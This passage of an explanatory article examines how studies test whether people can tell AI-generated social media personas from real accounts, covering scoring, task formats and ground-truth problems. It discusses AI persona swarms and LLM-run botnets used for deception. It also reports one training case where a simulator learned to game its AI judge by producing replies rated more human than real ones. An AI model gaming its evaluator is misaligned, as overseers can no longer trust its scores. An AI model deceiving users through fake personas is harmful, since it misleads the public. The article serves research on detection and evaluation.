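# Can people tell AI-generated social media personas from real users? How the tests are designed and what their results show

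## What does a test of AI-generated personas measure?

In a discrimination test of AI-generated personas, people look at social media accounts, some written by other people and some by a large language model, and try to tell which are which. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from an enormous collection of human writing. If told to write as a retired bus driver from Leeds who follows cricket and distrusts the council, it produces posts that such a man might plausibly have put on X or Reddit. A persona is an invented user whom a language model plays on a social platform through a profile, posts or both. A generated account has content from a language model, a real account is run and written by a person, and the judges are the participants who decide which is which.

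### A test with twenty accounts

In an invented example, a researcher picks ten real accounts whose owners post mostly about cycling and has a language model write ten more. She shuffles the twenty and shows them one by one to Anna, who labels each "real" or "generated". Anna labels seven of the ten generated accounts correctly, but she also labels four of the ten real accounts "generated". Her hit rate, the share of generated accounts that she called generated, is 70 per cent. Her false alarm rate, the share of real accounts that she called generated, is 40 per cent. She is right about 13 of the 20 accounts (seven generated and six real), or 65 per cent.

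The baseline for that figure is the chance level, the accuracy expected of judges who cannot tell the two kinds apart. Here it is 50 per cent, however often such a judge says "generated". Someone who says it at random for a share p of the accounts will on average be right about a share p of the generated ones and 1 − p of the real ones. Since there are equal numbers of each kind, the overall average is one half. If only two of the twenty accounts were generated, a judge could score 90 per cent by answering "real" every time.

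Suppose a second judge, Ben, is reluctant to label accounts "generated". He applies the label to only three accounts, all correctly. His hit rate is 30 per cent, his false alarm rate is zero, and his accuracy is (3 + 10) / 20, which is again 65 per cent. But Ben missed seven generated accounts, while Anna labelled four real users "generated". Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, so careful studies also calculate sensitivity (how well a judge separates the two kinds of account) and response bias (a tendency to favour one answer).

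All these figures depend on the ground truth, which is what the researchers know or assume each account to be. They know which accounts are generated because they made them, but they usually have to infer that the others are real. For *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues sent random Twitter users a simple question, read the replies by hand, and certified as human the 3,474 accounts that answered. A language model could answer such a question today, so a reply would now be weaker evidence that an account is human. Mistakes in the ground truth also make the scores wrong. If a model had written two of the ten "real" cycling accounts, a judge who identified every account correctly would label twelve accounts "generated" and be scored at 90 per cent, with two false alarms.

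### Two meanings of "persona"

In product design, "persona" has an older and different meaning. A designer's persona is a fictional customer, with a name, an age, a job and some habits, whom a team invents to keep a type of user in mind. One example is Henriette Bauer, 72, a retired secretary who has kept the smartphone her daughter gave her in a drawer for three years. She comes from a study by Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), *The Impostor is Among Us*. Ten specialists in human-computer interaction each wrote one such description, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote ten more. Then 54 people judged whether a human or an AI had written each one.

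Unlike the cycling experiment, which it resembles, this test uses only fictional people such as Henriette, and the correct answer depends only on who made the character up. In a test of social media personas, half the accounts belong to real people, and judges look at what those people posted. A designer's persona is a description in the third person. Findings about one kind of persona are therefore weak evidence about the other, but a literature search for "AI-generated personas" will return both.

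A persona also differs from a digital twin, which imitates one real individual. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had one author's friends and colleagues chat with a system built on ten years of that author's private messages. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), Twitter users rated tweets that models had written to imitate theirs, on a scale from "Definitely not me" to "Definitely me". Judges of a twin can compare it with somebody they know, but the bus driver from Leeds imitates no real individual, so people can only judge whether someone might have written like that.

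### From Turing's game to generated accounts

All these experiments descend from the imitation game that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The standard was therefore how often a human impostor succeeded in the same game. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the 70 per cent figure often quoted from the paper was a separate forecast. Turing's interrogator could also question both players, whereas most judges of social media accounts can only read.

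In the 2010s the tests moved to social networks, because automatic detectors were missing many of the platforms' fake accounts. *Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) examined whether cheap crowd labour could do better. Participants saw whole profiles from Facebook and from Renren, then the largest Chinese network, including the basic information, wall messages and photo albums, and judged each profile real or fake. Five years later, Cresci and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers to classify 4,428 Twitter accounts. Crowdworkers normally supply the labels in such projects, but here the researchers had labelled the accounts beforehand, so they could measure the workers' accuracy. People and fairly simple scripts produced the fakes in both studies, and nobody had yet got a machine to write a convincing persona from scratch.

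Tests of language-model text developed separately from the bot-spotting studies, among researchers who wanted to know how good the text was. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 people short passages by human authors or by GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. The passages were stories, local news and recipes, shown without an author's profile or history. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) returned to Turing's three-player format with live conversation, and instructed the models to adopt a humanlike persona. By then, researchers had also begun testing social media text. In an early experiment by Park and colleagues, which Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Collective Turing Test*, people tried to pick out forum discussions generated by GPT-3, but crowdworkers had written the human discussions for the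 study. Bouleimen and colleagues instead used genuine Reddit threads, and a Georgetown University study of political posts followed in November 2026. A test of persona accounts combines the whole profile used in bot-spotting studies with the machine-written text used in these later tests.

### Two purposes

Wang and colleagues wanted to police a platform. Most researchers who test personas now have one of two other aims, and evidence that is useful for the first of these may be of little use for the second.

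The first aim is to find out whether simulated users can stand in for people in research. Social scientists have begun to use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure in which a researcher gives the model some background characteristics, such as age and education, describes an experimental situation, and has the model predict how such a person would respond. Other researchers simulate whole societies, in which each member has a persona and often a memory of past events. They can then test a new feed algorithm or moderation rule without exposing real users to it. The results are useful only if the simulated users react as real users would.

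*Out of One, Many* (2022), an early paper on simulated survey samples, made a discrimination test the first of its four criteria. This "Social Science Turing Test" requires generated responses to be indistinguishable from parallel human texts. Judges in such a test assess individual accounts, but a researcher simulating a population also needs the accounts to have a realistic mix of opinions. Suppose that the ten generated cyclists are all convincing and all support compulsory helmets, while the ten real cyclists split five to five. A judge who reads the generated accounts one at a time has no reason to suspect any of them, since plenty of real cyclists support compulsory helmets. Yet a referendum on helmets would pass unanimously among the generated cyclists and tie among the real ones.

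A discrimination test measures perceived realism, which is whether personas look real to human judges. It does not measure behavioural realism, which is whether they measurably act as real users do, such as in how often they post, what share of their activity is replies, and how their opinions divide. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, make much the same distinction between subjective validation, in which they include the Turing test, and objective validation, which compares a model's output statistically with real-world data. They find that many studies of simulated societies rely on believability alone. Hullman and colleagues similarly conclude that judges' failure to tell simulated from human answers is only partial evidence and cannot guarantee that the simulation is free of systematic bias.

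The gap between plausible and accurate behaviour matters most where simulation would be most useful, which is in predicting situations that have not yet occurred, such as the effects of a new feed algorithm. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that simulations with merely plausible behaviour may fail under these conditions. Comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour therefore provides better evidence for this purpose. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) proposed having a model play the subjects in a known experiment and checking whether it reproduces the known result. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) measures how closely a model's output matches what actual users did. A simulation can succeed on these tests without fooling anyone. If the ten generated cyclists gave themselves away by their punctuation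 but divided on helmets as real cyclists do, judges would identify all ten, but the simulation would still predict the referendum result correctly.

The second aim is to estimate whether fake accounts would deceive the public. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas that adapt to the people they meet and create a false impression of agreement. *Swarm* here implies a good deal of autonomy. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the term "coordinated synthetic personas" only for fake accounts that human operators still largely direct. Perceived realism is the right thing to measure when estimating deception, because an account posing as a cyclist can pass for a real person's without expressing a typical cyclist's opinions.

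The experiment may not, however, resemble how people come across these accounts on a platform. Anna knew that some of the accounts were generated and was looking for them. Someone scrolling through a feed has no such warning and may be easier to fool. But a user can follow an account for weeks, and platforms can compare accounts with one another, which Anna could not do. Cresci and colleagues describe almost a thousand automated accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. Each had a photograph, a short biography and a few harmless posts a day, and looked ordinary until it was compared with the others, which also reposted every message from the candidate within minutes. Evidence about deception should therefore come from ordinary users who see what a platform would show them, ideally without a warning. Even then, it covers only how well people detect generated accounts, not how well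 platforms do.

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude from a single experiment that their judges' difficulty in telling AI personas from real users is both promising for social simulation and a warning about misuse. The experiment supports the warning more directly, because it measured whether the personas deceived people and did little to examine how the simulated users behaved.

### How judges answer

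The cycling experiment used a single-label task, in which the judge sees one account at a time and classifies it. This format is the closest to ordinary life, where people don't see accounts paired with a known fake. The possible answers vary between studies. Cresci and colleagues allowed "unable to classify" as a third answer, mainly for accounts that might become unavailable during the study. If judges may also use such an answer when they are unsure, 50 per cent is no longer the obvious chance level, and the researchers have to decide how to count the abstentions.

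In a paired task, the judge sees one real and one generated item and picks the real one. Bouleimen and colleagues showed two Reddit conversations of identical length and structure side by side under the same post. The Georgetown researchers asked the reverse question. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), 1,122 people saw pairs of posts and chose which one AI had probably written. The two questions are logically equivalent when each pair contains exactly one item of each kind. The three-player Turing test is a live version of the paired task. Ben can't be cautious in a paired task, because he has to label one of the two items as AI-generated. But the task is also easier in one respect, because he only has to decide which item looks more human, and users of real platforms almost never get that comparison.

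Researchers can instead show all twenty accounts together and have the judge tick every one that seems generated. A University of Notre Dame experiment did something similar. Its researchers had bots built on language models debate politics with people on the social network Mastodon for twelve days and then, according to the World Economic Forum's video *Social media users struggle to spot AI bots during political debates*, asked the people to select which participants had been bots. A judge who ticks six of the twenty cycling accounts at random will, on average, tick three generated ones and three real ones, for a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 30 per cent each. In this format, equal rates are the sign of guessing. An unticked box is ambiguous, because the judge may have thought the account real or may never have looked at it properly.

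Rating scales record how sure a judge is. Clark and colleagues used a four-point scale from "Definitely human-written" to "Definitely machine-generated", but for most analyses they collapsed it into two answers, so a "possibly" counted as much as a "definitely". The seven-point scale that Lazik and colleagues used can't be split the same way because its midpoint is neutral. Their participants also rated "human-crafted" and "AI-generated" as separate statements, so a person could agree with both.

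The wording of a scale can also conflate two judgments. Somebody may rate an account "fake" because a machine seems to have written it, or because it looks like the work of a human swindler. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a study of news articles, used separate continuous scales for the two, one from human to machine and the other from legitimate to fake. Having people rate only generated accounts for realism doesn't test whether they can tell those accounts from real ones. An average of six out of seven for the invented cyclists would be hard to interpret without the same judges' ratings of the real ones.

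## What are the judges shown: a post, a profile, a history or a live account?

Anna saw whole accounts. The researcher could instead have shown her one post from each of the twenty accounts, or put her on a private server with all twenty cyclists and let her talk to them for a week. All three experiments would be published as tests of whether people can spot AI-generated users, but their results could easily differ because judges can only use the clues available in each format.

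### One post or a thread

A judge shown a single post has very little to go on except its wording. "Lovely ride out to Otley this morning, legs like jelly now" may be slightly too tidy or cheerful, but plenty of people have written something like it, and a language model trained on their writing can do the same.

A thread shows judges the discussion around a post, so they can see whether a reply answers the one before it and whether strangers agree with each other too warmly. Judges in the Reddit experiment of Bouleimen and colleagues named politeness, conformity and repetition among their clues, and these are easier to see in a discussion than in a single comment. One courteous reply doesn't prove that an account is AI-generated, because real users can be courteous too, but a long argument without any swearing is odd. Even then, the judge may not be able to tell which accounts are AI-generated.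 If each participant appears only once in the thread, the judge also learns nothing about their earlier posts.

### Why a result for posts does not carry over to accounts

Suppose that the generated cyclists end 30 per cent of their posts with a question, the real ones end 20 per cent that way, and Anna has noticed the difference. When she sees a single post, her best strategy is to answer "generated" if it ends with a question and "real" if it doesn't. She will be right about 30 per cent of the generated posts and 80 per cent of the real ones. If there are equal numbers of each, she will be right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent she would get by guessing.

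If Anna instead sees fifty posts from each account, she can expect about fifteen questions from a generated account and about ten from a real one. If she answers "generated" whenever she counts thirteen or more, she will classify about 80 per cent of the accounts correctly. With 200 posts from each account and a threshold of fifty, that rises to about 95 per cent. She does better only because she has more posts, since each post is as hard to classify as before. These figures are generous because they assume that Anna has the patience to count and that all real cyclists ask questions at the same rate, when some ask far more than others. Still, people could score near chance on single posts and well on accounts, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

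Other clues appear only across several posts. A persona presented as a retired bus driver from Leeds may mention two daughters in March and say in June that he has no children. He may also post every forty minutes through the night. In *SimSpark* (2025), a study of simulated social media users, 25 people from a university found it hard to tell ordinary simulated agents from real users. Two further groups of 25 found it easier in two other experiments, because the agents there didn't behave like typical social media users. The groups were small and nobody in them was over 25, but the result fits the idea that behaviour can expose an account even when its sentences read normally.

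Showing judges more of an account doesn't always help them, because a forger can supply reassuring evidence too, such as a pleasant photograph, a complete biography and months of harmless posts. Someone who would have flagged an advertisement for a phone app on its own may excuse it among two hundred song lyrics.

### Profiles and posting histories

The profile card is the format closest to a post alone. It shows a name, a picture and a few personal details above one post. Rossi and colleagues used this format in an experiment. Judges can check whether the post suits its supposed author, but the details on the card are easy to invent or steal.

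The most informative test of whether a full history is much harder to fake well is older than today's language models. Cresci and colleagues had collected three groups of "social spambots", automated accounts with the profile and apparent habits of an ordinary user. One was the network that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome. The second promoted a mobile app for hiring artists and the third advertised goods on Amazon, and both posted harmless tweets in between. The researchers mixed these with genuine accounts and with traditional spambots, which repeatedly tweeted job offers, and put them all on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks. The judges were Twitter users who earned ten US cents for every five accounts. At least three judges classified each account, and the majority decided.

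Judges counted as trustworthy if they answered more than 70 per cent of the hidden test questions correctly, and 247 people from 42 countries did. During the study, 142 accounts disappeared or went private. Among the remaining accounts, the judges' majority verdict was correct for 1,385 of the 1,516 traditional spambots (91 per cent) and 1,267 of the 1,377 genuine accounts (92 per cent), but only 328 of the 1,393 social spambots (24 per cent).

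The 91 per cent is partly a result of the test questions, which included traditional spambots, so anyone who couldn't recognise those was likely to fail. There was no such filter for social spambots. The judges called 24 per cent of the social spambots "spambot", compared with only 8 per cent of the genuine accounts, so they had some sense of the difference and weren't doing worse than guessing, even though they missed three out of four social spambots.

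The judges caught 51 per cent of the Amazon advertisers but only 8 per cent of the Rome accounts. They wrongly accused genuine users at the same 8 per cent rate, so they could not tell the Rome accounts from real people. The judges and the format were the same for both groups, so the difference must lie in what the accounts did. An advertisement in a timeline is an obvious clue. The Rome accounts mostly tweeted quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and even a judge who read a whole timeline would find little that a human might not have posted. A judge shown single posts from these accounts would often have been reading words that a human had written.

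Synchronised reposting gave the Rome accounts away, but it doesn't show in any single account's history. Cresci and colleagues also tested an automatic method that writes each account's actions as a string of letters and flags accounts whose strings share a suspiciously long stretch. It caught 97 per cent of the Rome accounts and 86 per cent of the Amazon ones.

In an earlier crowd experiment on Facebook and Renren, hired workers also saw whole profiles, but the average worker did not perform well individually, according to *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014).

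Language models have improved the text that fake accounts post, but coordination between the accounts can still expose them. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts had stolen pictures and invented personas, and they replied to and reposted one another. Software for recognising machine-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination did. A test that shows judges one account at a time leaves out this evidence, however many posts it includes from each account.

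### Live accounts

A judge shown a live account can question it, which she can't do with an archive. If the account claims to belong to a bus driver, she can ask which depot he worked from, then ask again on another day to see whether the answer changes. She can also see how long he takes to reply and whether he remembers their earlier conversation.

Tests with live accounts are expensive and hard to control. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) draws on a platform experiment that recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom only 86 took an active part and 32 did so every day. Participants also choose whom they talk to, so one judge may have had forty exchanges with an account and another only two. An average of their judgments therefore combines judgments based on different amounts of evidence.

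The best-known live test of personas is the Notre Dame experiment on Mastodon. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) put 36 people and 30 bots on a private server to discuss world politics. They wrote ten personas and had GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat each play all ten. According to the University of Notre Dame's news article *AI Among Us*, each model had its own four-day round, after which the people said which accounts they thought were bots. They knew that the accounts included both people and bots, but not in what proportion. They were right 42 per cent of the time.

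The choice of persona affected the judgments far more than the choice of model. The two personas that people detected least often were women with political opinions, whom the researchers had described as organised and capable of strategic thinking. Brenner had expected Llama 2, the smaller model, to do worse, but it didn't. Each model had its own round, though, so other changes between rounds, such as the news or the participants' experience, could also have affected the results. The university also infers that bots designed to spread misinformation well are good at hiding what they are. Two personas out of ten are weak evidence for that, particularly because the researchers had based all ten on accounts that had spread misinformation successfully.

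A larger difficulty is that the humans were also playing characters. The researchers gave each of the 36 people a persona, written in the same way as the bots' instructions, and asked them to stay engaged with the other participants. A real account ordinarily belongs to someone posting as himself, but here the judge was comparing a machine playing a character with a person playing one, which removes much of the benefit of live contact. Vagueness about his depot would be suspicious in a real bus driver, but not in a volunteer who was assigned that role the same morning.

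### Forty-two per cent twice

In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, had people read threads from the live experiment instead of taking part in a conversation. That experiment had produced 24 threads with 3,025 replies, 2,566 of them written by bots. The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a site that finds paid participants for research, and showed each of them two threads, cut down to the opening post and the first five replies. Participants clicked on every reply they thought a bot had written, and any reply left unclicked counted as a vote for "human". The median participant finished in about six minutes.

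Accuracy was again 42 per cent. Only 54 of the 1,095 people classified all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two did so in both. If everyone had tossed a coin for each reply, about 67 would have classified at least one thread perfectly.

When asked for their reasons, the participants wrote about emotion and the mechanics of language, such as grammar, tone, punctuation, hashtags and emojis. A static reply offers little else to judge. Emojis are an unreliable clue, as some participants in *SimSpark* said emojis made certain agents more deceptive. The Notre Dame participants also reported feeling less comfortable with the replies they had marked as a bot's. The researchers connect this with the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human. But the participants rated their comfort after marking the replies, so the label may have caused the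 unease.

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues call the match between the two figures surprisingly close, but it doesn't show whether talking to an account helps people judge it. The figures aren't independent, because the survey used text that the same bots and role-playing humans had produced in the live study. The tasks also differed. In the live study, a few dozen people judged accounts after spending four days among them, while in the survey a large sample of strangers judged single replies. To learn what conversation adds, a researcher would have to randomly assign judges either to talk to a set of accounts or only to read them.

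The errors were different as well, as Radivojevic and colleagues themselves note. Anna and Ben had the same accuracy with different errors, and the comparison is looser still when the mix of items differs. Imagine a test with 85 generated items and 15 real ones, in which the judge catches 30 of the generated items and clears 12 of the real ones. That makes 42 right out of 100. In another test there are 50 of each, and the judge catches 12 and clears 30, which is 42 again. The judge in the test with 85 generated items applied the label "generated" to 35 per cent of the generated items and 20 per cent of the real ones, and so had some feel for the difference. In the evenly divided test the judge applied it to 24 per cent of the generated items and 40 per cent of the real ones, and had things the wrong way round. (For the same reason, neither Notre Dame figure can simply be set against a chance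 level of 50 per cent.)

The survey paper also gives a false negative rate of 49 per cent, but doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of. It is probably a share of all answers, because the numbers then fit: 42 per cent correct, 49 per cent missed bots and 9 per cent humans mistaken for bots. On that reading, the survey mostly measured the judges' reluctance to mark a reply as a bot's. If the figure were a share of the bot replies, the judges would have marked 51 per cent of those correctly. Overall accuracy could then be as low as 42 per cent only if they had also marked more than half of the human replies as a bot's, which conflicts with the paper's report that they leaned towards "human".

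Both studies are out of date, because they used models from 2023 and people have since had several years of practice at reading machine-written text.

### A person, or that person?

If a researcher swapped the posts of two real cyclists, a human would still have written every word, but a friend of either cyclist might notice the swap within a minute. Judging whether posts seem human is therefore a different task from judging whether they match a particular person.

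Recognising a particular person is easiest to separate from recognising human writing when all the text is human. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* includes such a task, with language models as the judges. GPT-4 read twenty of a Twitter user's older tweets and then decided whether further tweets were by that user or by somebody else. How hard it is to recognise a person evidently depends on who the alternatives are. GPT-4 scored between 93 and 95 out of 100 when the other tweets came from random users, but between 76 and 83 when they dealt with similar topics.

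Experiments with human judges have usually mixed the two questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small language model to reply as particular people would. During training, a larger model compared each reply with the person's real one and rewarded replies that could pass for it. The researchers capped the reward because, in early trials, the small model had learned to produce replies that the larger model rated as more human than the real ones.

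They then recruited 360 people for a paired task. Each participant read a user's earlier messages and two candidate replies to the same message, one real and one generated, then picked the one they thought the user had written. Some of the users came from a collection of chats with AI assistants and others from Reddit. The researchers tested the model trained with this "Turing reward", one trained only on examples, and one rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. Each figure in the table is based on 600 judgments and has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

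| How the model learned | Judges picked its reply: chats | Judges picked its reply: Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| From examples only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for matching the content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

In the chats, people who had just read a user's own messages chose the imitation more often than they chose the real user. On Reddit, the Turing reward did not detectably improve on the reward for matching content. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think Reddit is harder for people to judge than the chats, and they treat the human results as a check on broad trends.

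It is less clear that the judges were assessing fidelity to the user. They chose between the user's real reply and a machine's, so a participant who skimmed the history could pick whichever sounded more human and often be right. Comprehension questions guarded against complete inattention, but passing them doesn't show that participants used the history to decide. When the researchers gave the simulator a short summary of the user's habits instead of the messages themselves, an AI judge found its replies about as hard to distinguish from the user's, even though they were less similar to what the user had actually said. A reply's manner therefore seems to matter a lot to the judgment. A better test of fidelity would add a real reply by another user, which judges could rule out by knowing the person but not by looking for a human reply.

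The AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched or beat the majority vote of the human judges in most of the comparisons, so the human judges had usable evidence that they missed. This design can't show whether that evidence was about the user or about machine prose.

The person a model imitates is presumably the best judge of how faithful the imitation is. Only 19 people completed the study of Twitter users who rated imitations of their own tweets. Each rated 22 tweets, including five from each of four models and two that the participant had written. The instructions said that AI had generated all 22 and asked participants how likely they would be to write each one, so they had no reason to consider whether a tweet was written by a human.

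The researchers used the two real tweets as an attention check and dropped seven people who did not rate them "probably me" or "definitely me". That left twelve participants and sixty ratings for each model. Between 39 and 44 of each model's ratings (65 to 73 per cent) were "probably me" or "definitely me".

Those percentages need a comparison with how often people recognised their own real tweets. The remaining participants can't provide one, because the study dropped the seven people who did not claim all of their own. Those seven may not have been paying attention, or they may have read an old tweet, believed the instruction that a machine had written it, and disowned it. The original nineteen participants had 38 real tweets between them and left at least seven unclaimed, so they recognised at most 82 per cent. The imitations look rather good against that figure, although the two percentages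 come from different sets of people and the numbers are tiny.

No one rated tweets that imitated another participant either, so we can't tell how many of the accepted tweets were generic enough for almost anyone to accept. Most Twitter users, for example, could honestly say they would probably write "Happy Friday, everyone."

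## How are the real and the generated accounts chosen?

The researcher in the cycling example had a language model write ten of her accounts, but she has to confirm that people wrote the other ten. Every way of confirming this also narrows the range of people in the test, which can make the test easier or harder for the judges.

### Establishing that people wrote the real accounts

The simplest way to keep AI-generated text out of the real sample is to use old posts. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) took 11,000 tweets about eleven controversial topics from existing collections and used only those from before March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A stricter cutoff would be the beginning of 2019, before GPT-2 came out. Either date makes it unlikely that a language model wrote a given tweet, but neither excludes simpler automation, since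 scripts like those behind the Rome accounts were posting on Twitter years earlier.

Old posts are also about old events. One of the eleven topics was the war in Ukraine, and a tweet about it from before March 2022 must date from the first days of the full-scale invasion or from the years of fighting before it. A generated account that mentioned last week's news would stand out, so the researcher has to make the model write about the past too. The same tweets may also have been in the model's training data. Finally, the test compares the model with Twitter users from several years ago, before people read chatbot prose every day and perhaps picked up some of its habits.

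Checking an account owner's identity allows a researcher to use recent posts, but it doesn't establish who wrote them. A passport check can show only that the owner exists and that the account is theirs. Politicians' staff have long posted under their employers' names, and anyone can paste in a paragraph from a chatbot. A badge on the profile may prove even less, because X has sold its blue tick to subscribers since 2022.

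The researcher can instead recruit account owners, ask them how they write and get their permission to use their posts. She has to rely on their honesty and on whoever volunteers. People who are rude or reckless online will probably be less willing to let a university use their posts. If they stay away, the real accounts in the test will be politer than those on the platform, and so harder to tell from a chatbot's.

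Some researchers have people write texts for the experiment instead of using existing accounts. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports three experiments in which human writers and 13 language models answered the same prompts. Two were about an MP accused of misusing campaign funds, with texts written from a left-wing persona in one and a right-wing persona in the other. The third was about a change in the date of local elections. For each of four prompts, every model supplied 15 texts and the human writers together supplied 15, so each experiment had 840 texts, 60 of them by people. This design controls authorship and subject closely, as long as the writers don't secretly use a chatbot. But the people were writing disinformation on request, so their texts are not a sample of what left-wing or right-wing users post.

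*Social Simulacra* (Park and colleagues, 2022), an older and better-known experiment, compared discussions generated by GPT-3 with real conversations from existing subreddits, the separate communities that make up Reddit. Crowdworkers judged the discussions but did not write the human ones, and they were right 59 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows how GPT-3 compared with a real forum, but it is out of date because GPT-3 dates from 2020.

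Studies that need thousands of recent accounts often use software such as Botometer, which scores a Twitter account by how automated it looks. The researchers discard the accounts with high scores and treat the rest as human. One weakness is that this method can miss AI-written accounts, because someone who copies every post from a chatbot by hand behaves like any other user. The software may also flag people who write their own posts but schedule them a month ahead.

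The tool also makes mistakes, which can distort the test's results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are automated, and that the tool catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the human ones. The researcher then removes 40 automated accounts and 95 human ones. This cuts contamination from 5 per cent to just over 1 per cent, but it also removes the people who posted most like machines, many of whom the judges would probably have mistaken for machines too. Without them, the judges make fewer false alarms and appear more perceptive than they would on the platform itself.

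### When real people write with AI

A more basic problem is that many accounts mix human and generated writing. For example, the owner may ask a chatbot to phrase an opinion, then edit the result slightly and post it. Of the methods above, only using posts from before such chatbots were available reliably excludes this.

In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 public LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, a detector that sorts text into four classes from human-written to AI-generated. It classed 23.2 per cent of them as AI-generated. It also put 6.6 per cent of 109,355 posts from between 2012 and March 2022 in that class, almost certainly by mistake. If the detector errs equally often on recent posts, AI generated at least (23.2 − 6.6) / (100 − 6.6), or about 18 per cent, of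 them. The share is higher if the detector misses any. People generally use LinkedIn under their own names and list their employers, so most of those who posted AI-generated text would have passed an identity check.

Filtering the real accounts with a detector of this kind can distort a test. EditLens classified only 42 per cent of the old posts as human-written, so a researcher who kept only those would reject more than half of a collection that people had almost certainly written. The writers she kept would be those who sounded least like a chatbot, and this selection would make the judges' task easier. The detector is also unsuited to short posts. Wu and colleagues dropped every post under fifty words, which removed 29 per cent of their collection and would have removed nearly all ordinary tweets.

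The risk of including AI-assisted writing depends on which accounts the researcher picks. The fifth of LinkedIn authors with the highest AI scores posted 5.3 times on average during the nine months, against 3.9 times for the fifth with the lowest, so choosing active accounts brings in more AI-assisted writing. A sample of political posts may contain less of it than LinkedIn as a whole, because politics was the subject of 5.9 per cent of light AI users' posts but only 1.6 per cent of heavy users'. People write at length on LinkedIn to impress employers and customers, which is unusual for a social network, so its figures shouldn't be applied to X or Reddit.

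The trend is similar outside social media. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers more than five million webpages and estimates that the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25 per cent by August 2026. The share was highest among pages that few others link to. The estimate is for webpages rather than accounts, but a researcher who collects recent text from the open web as human writing, without checking it, should now expect a good deal of it to be AI-generated.

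*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested how people judge human posts that a model has altered. Participants who gave a definite verdict called altered posts AI 276 times and human 275 times, and untouched posts AI 48 times and human 144 times. They therefore suspected half of the altered posts and a quarter of the untouched ones. If models had similarly altered a fifth of the "real" posts in another test, and its judges reacted the same way, the apparent false alarm rate would be 30 per cent instead of 25. In some of those apparent false alarms, the judges would have correctly detected AI editing.

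Whether an AI-polished post counts as real should depend on the purpose of the test. A researcher simulating LinkedIn users may want to include polished posts among the real ones, because that is what LinkedIn users now publish, while one testing whether people can recognise machine prose has to exclude them. Either way, the researcher needs to decide before collecting the accounts, since afterwards she could choose whichever definition gives the better-looking score.

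### What mislabelled accounts do to the score

Contamination would lower Anna's measured accuracy. Her hit rate was 70 per cent and her false alarm rate 40 per cent, which gave her an accuracy of 65 per cent. Suppose these are her long-run rates, and that in the next test a fifth of the accounts labelled "real" are generated. She will judge 70 per cent of those accounts to be generated, and 40 per cent of the real ones. Her apparent false alarm rate is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40, or 46 per cent, and her measured accuracy is the average of 70 and 54, or 62 per cent.

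She was 15 points above chance and now appears to be 12 points above it, so she has lost a fifth of her margin. This holds generally. If a share *m* of the supposedly real accounts is generated, and the two kinds are equally common in the test, then

measured accuracy = 50% + (1 − *m*) × (true accuracy − 50%).

The same formula applies to paired tasks, for a slightly different reason. When both items in a pair are generated, there is no right answer, and the judge matches the researcher's label half the time by chance. If a share *m* of the pairs are like this, the score moves a fraction *m* of the way towards 50 per cent. The most accurate judges lose the most percentage points. At 25 per cent contamination, a true accuracy of 90 per cent is measured as 80 per cent, and a true accuracy of 60 per cent as 57.5 per cent.

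The formula assumes that the generated accounts mistakenly labelled as real look like the ones the researcher made. If they are cruder, perhaps because an older, simpler bot produced them, judges will spot them easily and be marked wrong each time, so the measured score can fall further than the formula predicts. If they are more convincing than the researcher's, the score falls less than predicted.

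### The Georgetown study and its critic

In November 2026, Sejin Paik, Tiago Ventura, Lisa Singh and colleagues published a study of posts about the 2024 US presidential debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Georgetown University's *McCourt Faculty Find People Struggle to Tell AI From Human Political Posts* (2026) presents the study as evidence that human judgment is only a limited defence against AI-generated political posts. According to Crónica Viva, the study used 696 posts by users of several platforms and 1,690 posts that AI had generated to imitate human ones.

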